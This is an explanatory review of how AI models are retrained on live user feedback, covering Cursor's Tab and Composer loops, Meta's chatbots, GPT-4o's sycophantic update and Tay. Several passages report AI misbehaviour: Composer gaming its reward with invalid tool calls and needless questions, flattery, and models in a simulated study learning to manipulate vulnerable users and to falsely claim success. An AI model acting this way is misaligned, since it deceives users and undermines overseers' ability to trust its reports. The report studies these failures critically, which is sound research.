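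Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence because the researchers know what the model has learned. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, discusses work by Yuan and colleagues in which models first learned individual functions, such as *f* and *g*, but never the combination *f*(*g*(*x*)). RL then taught them the combination. For example, a model that can reverse a word and double its letters might learn through RL to do both, turning "cat" into "ttaacc". *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that the RL-trained model kept its advantage over the original up to 512 attempts when the original already had the component skills, but that the original caught up within 32 attempts when it lacked them.

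Qu found that RL failed to improve small models that performed every component skill reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, because there was no success to reward. A modest number of worked examples combining the skills fixed this. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that RL creates abilities only when search, interaction or new information changes what the model generates. TTT-Discover's kernel results fit this view, because training helped little until attempts could build on earlier solutions.

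A model might have every skill a dangerous task requires and still pass a safety test because it never completes the whole task. If users later supply a few complete examples, further training could teach it to combine those skills. Sampling whole attempts before release would miss this risk, but testing each skill separately would at least give a warning.

### When a prompt is not enough

A new ability is less relevant to weight updates if a longer prompt could also produce it. In *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched a 70-billion-parameter one at classifying banking queries, without any training, when its prompt included enough examples. But the larger model's score dropped when the prompt contained the most examples, so adding examples doesn't help indefinitely.

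*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on sequences of tasks, mostly with Qwen3-8B. In one sequence, the model learned to use tools, then to answer financial questions, and then to answer biology questions. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, quickly improved the finance score, but almost all of the gain disappeared during the biology stage. Self-distillation, which updates the weights while keeping the model close to its previous version, was the only method that finished at or above its starting score on all three tasks.

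This is an advantage if one model has to retain everything it learns. But GEPA had to reuse and rewrite a single prompt, whereas a company could keep a separate prompt for each subject and load the right one.

GEPA worked best for learning facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, but it damaged knowledge of some unchanged facts. Self-distillation did more damage, lowering the score on unchanged facts from about 0.30 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO, a common form of RL, modestly improved scores on new facts without the same loss. The eight methods tested did not include ordinary retrieval, the obvious alternative for facts that change.

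The third test was to predict from companies' annual filings whether their shares would rise over the next 30 days. Self-distillation scored about 62% on future years, while prompt methods got worse. But the self-distilled model scored only about 50% on past years, including those it had trained on, and fewer future years remained as training went on. The 62% may therefore be due more to the market in the last years tested than to learning, even though it looks as if the weights collected weak evidence that no short set of instructions captures.

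A written playbook and fine-tuning both helped models carry out chains of actions in an email program. The playbook raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning on successful examples from a stronger agent raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success from zero to 40.0%. These figures don't show which approach is better, because the models differed in size and in the help they received.

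## How do companies retrain models on live use, and how fast do they improve?

A few companies train their models on what happens when customers use them. The coding company Cursor has the fastest documented retraining loop and can release a new version of its coding agent as often as every five hours. For that loop, it has reported changes of 2% to 10% in measures such as how many of the agent's edits users keep. Other companies retrain every few weeks or months, and some report larger changes, but these too are mostly in measures of how people use a product. No company appears to have published how fast live training improves a model's general abilities.

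### Learning when not to make a suggestion

Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and suggests it. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, published by Cursor in September 2025) explains how the company trains this model on users' reactions. Tab runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor. It handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has plenty of data on which suggestions people want.

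In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user will accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it earns on average

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance is therefore worth showing, but one with a 10% chance isn't. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can then suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

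The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and users accepted 250, the new one would make 790 and users would accept 253. Unwanted suggestions would fall from 750 to 537. Programmers benefit from fewer interruptions, but these figures are weak evidence that the model writes better code.

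Filtering a frozen model's suggestions might achieve some of the same effect. Jackson and colleagues mention a 2022 analysis which found that GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a small statistical model with 11 inputs to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. They don't compare Tab's training with such a filter.

### Why the data has to be fresh

Tab's training uses a policy gradient, a form of RL that estimates how the average reward would change if the weights changed:

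gradient = average of *R* × ∇ ln π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the model takes action *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward for doing so. The estimate is correct only if the actions come from the current version of the model. After one update, the reactions already collected are responses to an older version's actions.

Suppose, for example, that Tab usually completes a single line and offers to rewrite a whole function only in easy cases, where users nearly always accept. An update makes rewrites more common. The old data includes only the easy rewrites, which users nearly always accepted, so a second update on that data would push the model to offer rewrites in harder cases too. Only new data would show users rejecting those. Cursor therefore releases each updated model and collects users' reactions to it before updating it again. For Tab, each round took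 1.5 to 2 hours.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the value of fresh data for Meta's AI characters, which people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained two copies of one checkpoint with RL, one on conversations with the latest version and the other on conversations with earlier versions. They then ran an A/B test, giving each copy to a randomly chosen group of users. Among people who used the characters at all, those given the copy trained on recent conversations used them 10.6% more. Both copies wrote new replies during training, so the second copy's data was old only in the conversations leading up to those replies. Reusing old replies as well would probably do more harm.

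### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's agent. It reads files, runs commands and makes edits across a whole project. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding sessions, but a simulation can copy a user's computer much more easily than it can copy the user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post from March 2026, describe how the company added training on real sessions:

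1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model for them.
2. The editor records how they respond, usually within an hour of a suggested edit, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions.
3. Software converts the responses into rewards.
4. The training system calculates an adjustment to all the model's weights and applies it.
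5. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' coding sessions.
6. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

Cursor's cycle of retraining on live use takes about five hours. Transferring the new weights is practical because reinforcement learning changes them so little at each step. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the compressed difference between the weights at one training step and the next was a few gigabytes in simulated training, for a model with about a trillion parameters. Cursor uses the same transfer system for its live updates.

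Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, called live training "pretty inefficient" in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. In simulation, the model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times and learn from the differences between attempts, but a real user provides only one attempt. Expensive chips also sit idle while Cursor waits for users to react to the latest version. A failed experiment in the product gives users bad code, whereas one in simulation only wastes some computing time.

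Live training also can't create a good model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies some of the infrastructure, compared live training to a cherry on top. Cassano expects the update cycle to get longer at some point, because agents are taking on longer tasks and users will take longer to judge the results. A more capable agent could therefore be updated less often.

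### What the Composer 1.5 figures measure

Jackson and colleagues report that in A/B testing of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%.

They don't report how long the training ran, how many updates separated the versions, the starting levels, or the margins of error. They also don't say whether the changes are relative or in percentage points, though relative is the more natural reading because the table also includes latency.

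None of the three is a test of general ability. An agent can respond faster without becoming more capable, and users may keep a larger share of its edits because it attempts fewer difficult ones. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives a more informative result for Cursor's simulated training. On tasks held out from training, both the average score and the best score from several attempts rose during RL, which is some evidence against pure sharpening. Cursor has not published an equivalent result for its training on live use.

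Live training seems to have improved Cursor's agent somewhat more than a better search tool did, but by the same order of magnitude. Cursor compared the same model with and without a search tool that finds code by meaning. The tool increased code retention by 0.3%, and by 2.6% in large codebases (ZenML, 2025). Dissatisfied requests were 2.2% more common without it (AI Engineer, 2026). These measures may be defined slightly differently from those in the Composer test.

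### Two ways Composer exploited its reward

Composer has to call tools to read files or run commands. Cursor originally threw away any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Composer then began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid negative rewards. Invalid calls never received a positive reward, so training probably encouraged them indirectly. Real attempts at hard tasks kept receiving negative rewards and became less likely, which made invalid calls more likely. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the examples with invalid calls and counting them as failures. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how they discovered the problem.

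In the other case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, so it lost no reward for code it didn't write. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if not, while a question earns 0. Whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of success, the question scores better, even if the request was perfectly clear. This fault is hard to spot in a single conversation because a question is often the right response to an ambiguous request. Cursor noticed it by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward to stabilise that rate, which would have dropped steeply without intervention.

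Cursor says it caught this problem through monitoring, not through the tests that each checkpoint has to pass. That may matter because a behaviour that shifts slightly with every update can pass each comparison with the previous version and still end up far from where it started.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is riskier in live training but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a cheating model scores higher, whereas real users notice when their work doesn't get done. This is a fair point about failures that annoy people, but users provide much less protection against behaviour they enjoy, such as the flattery in OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o.

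### Meta's fifteen versions

Meta's characters are an example of slower retraining. Nie and colleagues describe 15 versions built on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024. Eight more followed by April 2025, roughly one every five weeks. This is periodic retraining, because staff choose, test and release each version.

For each version, Meta filters recent conversations for privacy and safety, and paid annotators compare or rewrite replies. Meta uses their judgements to train reward models, which predict which reply people will prefer. It then fine-tunes the chat model on high-scoring replies and applies reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues describe the process as starting from the original Llama checkpoint, so the improvements seem to build up more in the data and reward models than in one continuously updated set of weights.

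Week-long A/B tests measured engagement breadth, meaning how regularly people used the characters, and engagement depth, meaning how much the people who used them did so. Seven of the eight public versions increased both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Some of the increase came from new features, such as letting the characters generate images on request, which added 1.7% to breadth.

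The exception, version 12, raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. A reward model based on user conversations had scored version 12's replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, well above the usual win rate of 50% to 65%. A reward model based on internal conversations scored them higher in only 43.7%. RL had pushed the model towards replies that one reward model scored highly but actual people did not like. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

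Meta also found that users' reactions made poor rewards for chat. People tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the model is thanking them or wishing them goodnight, so a system trained to predict thumbs-ups learns to favour flattery. They seldom reward a useful clarifying question. Meta therefore used predicted reactions only to help select training examples, and relied on annotators for the main reward. Cursor may be able to use reactions more directly because it can measure whether a code edit is still there later, which is firmer evidence than a thumbs-up.

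Old conversations can reinforce a model's habits too. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues hid all emojis from the reward model so it couldn't favour them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 RL steps, because the model copied the style of the earlier messages in each conversation.

Engagement rose, but scores on two tests of general ability fell. Version 7, the last before the launch, scored 50.5% on the MATH benchmark and 66.6% on a set of programming problems, while the Llama model it started from scored 68.0% and 86.0%. Nie and colleagues don't report these scores for the eight public versions, so it is unknown how training on large-scale public use affected general ability.

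### Other coding assistants

Tencent trains a code-suggestion model on programmers' corrections. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's software saves the text before and after the cursor when the model suggests code. Once the programmer has moved on, the software treats whatever is now between those two pieces of text as the correct answer. A larger language model trims it to the length of a single suggestion, a verifier removes bad examples, and Tencent uses ordinary fine-tuning to train a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest.

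Over five months, the share of the model's suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The share of their code written by the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, so acceptance didn't rise only because the model made fewer suggestions. Among users outside the company, acceptance rose from 25.0% to 37.6%.

Dong and colleagues attribute the five-month rise to repeated improvements in how they extracted, rewrote, filtered and mixed the training examples. The main training set stayed at 50,000 examples, equivalent to less than 2% of the about 2.7 million requests the product handled each day, so the rise doesn't directly measure how fast a model learns from experience. More data probably helps too, since scores on an offline Python test generally rose as the researchers increased the number of examples from 30,000 to 200,000.

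Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) gives an unusually complete record of failed attempts. It describes 15 fine-tuning runs, 208 RL runs and 24 candidates for A/B testing, which led to two finished models. A language model graded the answers during training, while users' reactions helped staff choose between candidates. Many candidates made things worse, for example by duplicating code or putting it in the wrong place.

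The second finished model replaced two older ones. On its own, it displayed suggestions 10.8% sooner, but users dismissed 12.2% more of them and kept 13.3% fewer of the suggested characters after 30 seconds. Microsoft then changed the editor too, and dismissals fell to 10.1% below the original level, with a margin of error of 9.9 points. That result isn't statistically significant after correction for the 12 measures tested. In a separate comparison with the weights held fixed, not repeating suggestions that the user had ignored cut dismissals by 22.4%, so a product measure can improve substantially without any improvement in the model.

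A single round of training can have a larger effect than Cursor reported. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (2026) compares Google's ordinary Gemini model with a version fine-tuned for the company's own engineers. The engineers accepted about 4.5% more of the tuned model's code, and accepted code was 16.8% more likely to remain in the final submission. Gemini probably had more room to improve than Composer 1.5 because it started as a general model without this specialised training.

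### Claims about Grok

The evidence that xAI frequently updates its chatbot Grok is much weaker. After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, xAI said that X's millions of users allowed it to "quickly identify and update the model", CBS News reported. The company gave no details of the method, so "update" could mean new weights, new instructions in the prompt, or a new filter.

In early 2026, Elon Musk promised weekly upgrades to Grok 4.20. BASENOR's *Grok 4.20 Is Live* (2026), a shop's blog post that relays his statements, attributes the upgrades to a "Rapid Learning Architecture". Aigazine describes a weekly cycle of deployment, data collection, learning and A/B tests. Neither source includes technical documentation or before-and-after measurements for the weekly versions, so they don't establish that Grok's weights changed every week or that user feedback drove the changes.

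Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, has since bought Cursor. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5, which it trained alongside Cursor, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SpaceXAI therefore owns the fastest documented system for retraining a model on live use and also makes a general-purpose model. But Grok 4.5 was an ordinary named release, and Axios mentions no live updates to its weights.

### Why update frequency is not a rate of improvement

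The published figures don't show how fast Composer improved, because they include neither the number of updates nor the time span behind its 2.28% gain in the share of edits that users keep. The gain could have come from a single update or from a whole month of them. A five-hour cycle allows up to 144 updates in a 30-day month, and with that many, each would have added less than 0.02% on average. If a single update produced the whole gain, later updates could not plausibly have matched it for a month, because the share would have become about 26 times as high, and it can't exceed 100%.

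The shortest interval between Cursor's versions is five hours, and the average is longer. Some checkpoints may fail their tests, and others fix problems caused by earlier updates, as when Cursor corrected its reward for edits. Many small updates may therefore improve a model no more than one large update would. Cursor's main reason for updating so often is to keep its training data fresh.

Composer's larger gains in ability came with its named releases. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* gives these scores, in per cent:

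| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base for Composer 2 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 40.0 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

The CursorBench score rose by 23 points between October 2025 and March 2026. Cursor credits Composer 2's performance to further pretraining on code, followed by large-scale RL in simulated sessions. It built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, rather than from Composer 1.5, so any changes live training had made to Composer 1.5's weights didn't carry over. Cursor may still have reused the data and what its staff had learned. It started from Kimi K2.5 again for Composer 2.5, and credited that model's performance to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods.

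Cursor could measure how fast live training alone improves Composer by saving checkpoints over several months, making no other changes to the model, and testing them all on the same tasks. The March post charts Composer's training score over successive checkpoints, but a training score is a poor substitute for this test because it can rise without the model getting better at the tasks. For example, Composer made broken tool calls that kept its failures out of the training data.

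## How quickly can user reactions change a chat assistant's behaviour?

Training on user reactions can change a chat assistant's tone and habits within days. Meta took a day or two to train a version of its assistant that attracted 28% more "Love" reactions, though that version also kept saying goodbye unnecessarily. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o four days after it started releasing it, because the model had become too flattering. Both updates mainly changed how the assistants tended to behave, rather than what they were able to do. The best evidence that public feedback can improve a chatbot's answers comes from Meta's BlenderBot 3. That work took months and depended on filtering what users sent.

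### Tay's day on Twitter

It is unclear how much Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from users, though people often cite it as proof that they can corrupt a learning system in hours. Tay posted on Twitter in the style of a teenage girl. It began tweeting on Wednesday 23 March 2016, and Microsoft shut it down early on Thursday, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft's AI Twitter bot goes dark after racist, sexist tweets* (2016). By then it had sent over 96,000 tweets, as MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported. Some praised Hitler. Microsoft apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to BBC's *Tay*.

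Many of Tay's worst tweets required no learning. Anyone who told Tay "repeat after me" could make it post whatever they typed next (Walker, 2016), and a chatbot with frozen weights could do the same. *Repeat After Me*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, argues that the command was a rule left over from older chatbot software and that poor quality control caused the whole affair.

There are some signs that Tay also learned. One of its developers had said that it got smarter the more people talked to it, and Microsoft told Fortune (2016) that some replies were inappropriate "as it learns". A report carried by Zeus News found that many offensive tweets were copies made on request but that others were unprompted. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which the company set up with the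 non-profit MITRE. MITRE's current entry on Tay, reproduced by PromptRiskDB, says that the abuse skewed Tay's dataset and that Tay then repeated such language to innocent users.

Tay's unprompted abuse is still weak evidence that its weights changed. Tay might have stored users' phrases and reused them, or it might have been able to produce the abuse from the start, since Microsoft built it partly from public data, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Microsoft could have found out by asking copies of Tay saved before and after its day online the same questions, without giving either copy access to earlier conversations. It does not appear to have published such a test, or any technical account of how Tay learned.

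Meyer (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* that when Tay briefly came back on 30 March, it got stuck in a loop and tweeted "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. This looks more like an ordinary software fault than something users had taught it.

### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong with GPT-4o, so this case is much better documented. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, it fine-tuned the model on good answers and then applied RL with several reward signals. Staff tested many small changes separately and combined the promising ones into one new model. The weights therefore changed in one batch before release, not while GPT-4o was talking to people, and everyone who received the update got the same fixed version.

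The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (Sycophancy is telling people what they want to hear.)

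OpenAI's offline evaluations before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, for which OpenAI had no release test. The company decided that the positive signals from users outweighed the testers' doubts. But its A/B tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that people liked for the wrong reasons.

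OpenAI began releasing the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

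OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each release, try some updates on volunteers first, and hold back a model that behaves badly even if its A/B test results look good.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company called it an early assessment and published no experiment in which it retrained the model without the thumbs reward. It also didn't publish a measure of how much more sycophantic the model had become or say how long the training took. The four days between release and rollback show how quickly a bad update can reach hundreds of millions of people and how quickly staff noticed, but not how much feedback it took to change the model.

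### How a reward for approval favours flattery

Users usually approve of good answers, which is why companies train on their reactions. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But RL reinforces whatever raises the reward, including poor answers that users like.

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone shows an assistant a weak business plan and asks whether to put their savings into it. A candid answer points out the flaws. A flattering answer praises the plan. The developer's main reward model gives the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.6, while users give a thumbs-up to 50% of the candid answers and 90% of the flattering ones. The developer then trains on

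reward = main score + *w* × chance of a thumbs-up

where *w* sets how much the thumbs count.

| *w* | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Candid answer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 1.10 | 1.14 | −0.04 |

With *w* at 0.3, training still favours the candid answer. Suppose another change, perhaps to the training data, also cuts the candid answer's lead by 0.12. If the developer tests that change alone, the lead is again 0.08 and nothing looks wrong. With both changes, the flattering answer scores 0.04 higher than the candid one, and each further round of RL makes flattering answers more common. Changes that pass separate tests can therefore fail in combination, as OpenAI suspects happened in April.

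The same thing can happen without any flattery, as when Cursor's Composer learned to ask needless questions.

### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Users of the Meta AI assistant can press and hold on a reply to give it a heart, or Love reaction, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict how likely a reply was to get a heart. They trained it on a million replies, a tenth of which had received one.

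At first, the reward model predicted Love reactions very well. Across ten versions of the assistant that were not trained directly to get these reactions, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions that Meta saw in A/B tests. People whose first-day chats included more Love reactions were also more likely to still be using the assistant a week or two later.

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three had rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), and they differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

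| | No Love reward | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million replies | About 1,000 | About 1,097 (+9.7%) | About 1,280 (+28%) |
| Score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 280 extra hearts per million replies. The 9.7% figure has a margin of error that runs from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but those percentages mean little because the zero point on such a reward model's scale is arbitrary. Still, the helpfulness score was lower when hearts had more weight in training.

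The goodbyes arose because, as with the thumbs-ups for Meta's AI characters, people often give hearts at the end of a conversation. Replies containing "bye" were therefore twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the heaviest Love weight sometimes answered an unclear message with a goodbye and then said goodbye again on every turn. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

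Otherwise, the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at telling true replies from false ones, so training on it could do little to improve the assistant's factual accuracy. It also tended to give lower scores to justified refusals, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract that.

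Each training run took one to two days on 256 high-end chips. This is the clearest public figure for how quickly user reactions can change a large assistant, but it excludes the time needed to collect the heart reactions.

### Simulated users who approve of harm

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when some users approve of answers that harm them. It used simulated users because encouraging real people to drink or gamble would be unethical.

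The experiment started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model replied to users played by another language model, which also rated the replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The software used these labels to update the model's weights before the next round. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

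| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for an urge such as drinking, gambling or theft | To encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Hearing that the booking had worked | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | Whatever came before a choice that felt good in the short term | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk |
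| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

At first, every simulated user could be won over in this way, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues made only some users vulnerable and gave the model a short background note on each person. Even when just 2% were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else suitable advice. The notes had to distinguish the vulnerable users in some way, but they didn't have to call anyone gullible.

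A hypothetical example shows why so few vulnerable users are enough to change the assistant's behaviour. Suppose vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of careful advice 50% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 30% of the time and of careful advice 80% of the time. If 2% of users are vulnerable, giving everyone careful advice gets 79.4% approval and giving everyone encouragement gets 31.2%. Encouraging only the vulnerable users and giving the rest careful advice gets the most approval, 80.2%. A developer who watched only the average approval rate would see it rise by less than one point and would have no reason to worry.

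Standard tests often missed the change too. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and there was no difference when 2% of therapy users were vulnerable.

Williams and colleagues tried two kinds of safeguard, the first of which was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's benchmark scores, which made the model look safer than it was.

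They then had GPT-4o-mini read the training conversations and remove harmful ones. They tried several versions of this filter, including one that used the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model instead learned to raise doubts about the trip, for example by mentioning bad weather. The filter was much worse at detecting this. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by training on the borderline ones that got through.

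When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the model almost always used that reasoning to justify the harmful advice as good for the user. The problem also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model.

These experiments show that the training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would in a real product. The booking tool always failed, and the researchers call the feedback in the risky-choice setting unrealistic. Real users also give feedback far less consistently than a language model following a script. But in a product with hundreds of millions of users, a small share rewarding bad advice would be enough to cause manipulation, and a company that checks only average satisfaction would probably not notice.

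### BlenderBot 3 and the trolls

User feedback can also improve a chatbot if the developer cleans the feedback first. In August 2022, Meta put BlenderBot 3, a 175-billion-parameter chatbot, on a public website for adults in the United States. People could mark each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and give a reason for disliking it. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) says the chatbot "continually learns", but a footnote explains that training takes place in large batches and that the model is "not updated online", so its weights stayed fixed while people talked to it.

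Many of those people were not trying to help. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,000 conversations from the first three and a half months. They classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and 26% of conversations were adversarial by this definition. Crowdworkers judged 75% of users' messages good in ordinary conversations, compared with 45% in adversarial ones.

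Honest feedback was unreliable as well. Crowdworkers gave a good rating to 53% of the replies that users had marked as nonsensical, compared with 82% of replies with no feedback. The marks therefore carried some information, but a developer who treated every thumbs-down as a mistake would punish many decent answers.

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) looked for ways to filter out trolls. They trained a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from simulated users. Its error rate rose from 4% when all the users were honest to 31% when half were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels.

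The best filter tested relies on trolls tending to misbehave repeatedly. The software splits the data into parts, trains a model on all but one, and checks the model's predictions against the labels in the remaining part. If a user's labels disagree with the predictions too often, the software discards everything from that user. It then removes any other labels that disagree with the predictions. This cut the error rate from 31% to 12%, compared with 8% for a perfect filter. When there were no trolls, filtering raised the error rate by only one percentage point.

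The filter failed against trolls who sent only subtly hostile messages and labelled them all safe, raising the error rate from 21% to 28%. This was probably because the labels were all wrong in the same way, so a model trained on some of them agreed with the rest. A coordinated group could therefore do more damage than the same number of people misbehaving at random.

Xu and colleagues then used the real BlenderBot data to train a better chatbot. They compared methods on a 3-billion-parameter version by measuring the share of its replies that a reward model classified as good and how closely the replies matched ones written by experts.

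| Training data added | Replies judged good | Match with expert replies (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Users' thumbs as given | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model trained on users' thumbs | 89.5% | 16.8 |
| Labels from a reward model also trained on crowdworkers' ratings and safety data | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, with a second round | 94.5% | 17.8 |

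Training directly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings gave no clear gain. Training a reward model on those ratings worked better, probably because it averaged out some of the noise and could label replies that nobody had rated. The reward model that also learned from crowdworkers did best, so part of the improvement came from paid labour. The scores also favour methods that trained on the reward model's labels, because the same kind of model produced them.

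Human judges confirmed the improvement in the full-size model, for which Xu and colleagues also discarded praised replies from conversations with users who had behaved badly. After three rounds of training, crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies good, up from 85.3% for the original. That comparison used only 213 conversations, all of them safe, but members of the public also preferred the new model. They gave a thumbs-up to 3.47% of its replies, compared with 2.12% before, and a thumbs-down to 1.40%, compared with 1.63%.

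Training on the reward model's labels improved the small model's replies but did not make them safer in the most hostile conversations, where the share of safe replies went from 64% to 60%. Xu and colleagues raised this share above 99% by adding examples of how to decline a sensitive topic and examples of ordinary conversations where declining would be wrong.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Signal | Did the weights change? | Speed | What changed |
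|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Users' messages | Unknown | Under a day online | What it posted, partly by copying on request |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Thumbs, combined with other rewards | Yes, in one release | Training time unpublished; rollback began after four days | Propensity: more flattery |
| Meta AI with Love reward | Predicted hearts, with helpfulness and safety rewards | Yes, once per version | One to two days of training | Propensity: cheerful tone, more goodbyes |
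| Williams and colleagues' models | Simulated ratings | Yes, every round | A few rounds | Propensity: manipulation, sometimes of a small minority |
| BlenderBot 3 | Filtered thumbs and crowdworkers' ratings | Yes, in batches | Months | Quality of replies, probably through both capability and propensity |

Tay is the only assistant here that may have changed while people were talking to it, and its case has the weakest evidence. In the other cases, developers or researchers collected reactions, trained a new version, and then deployed or tested it.

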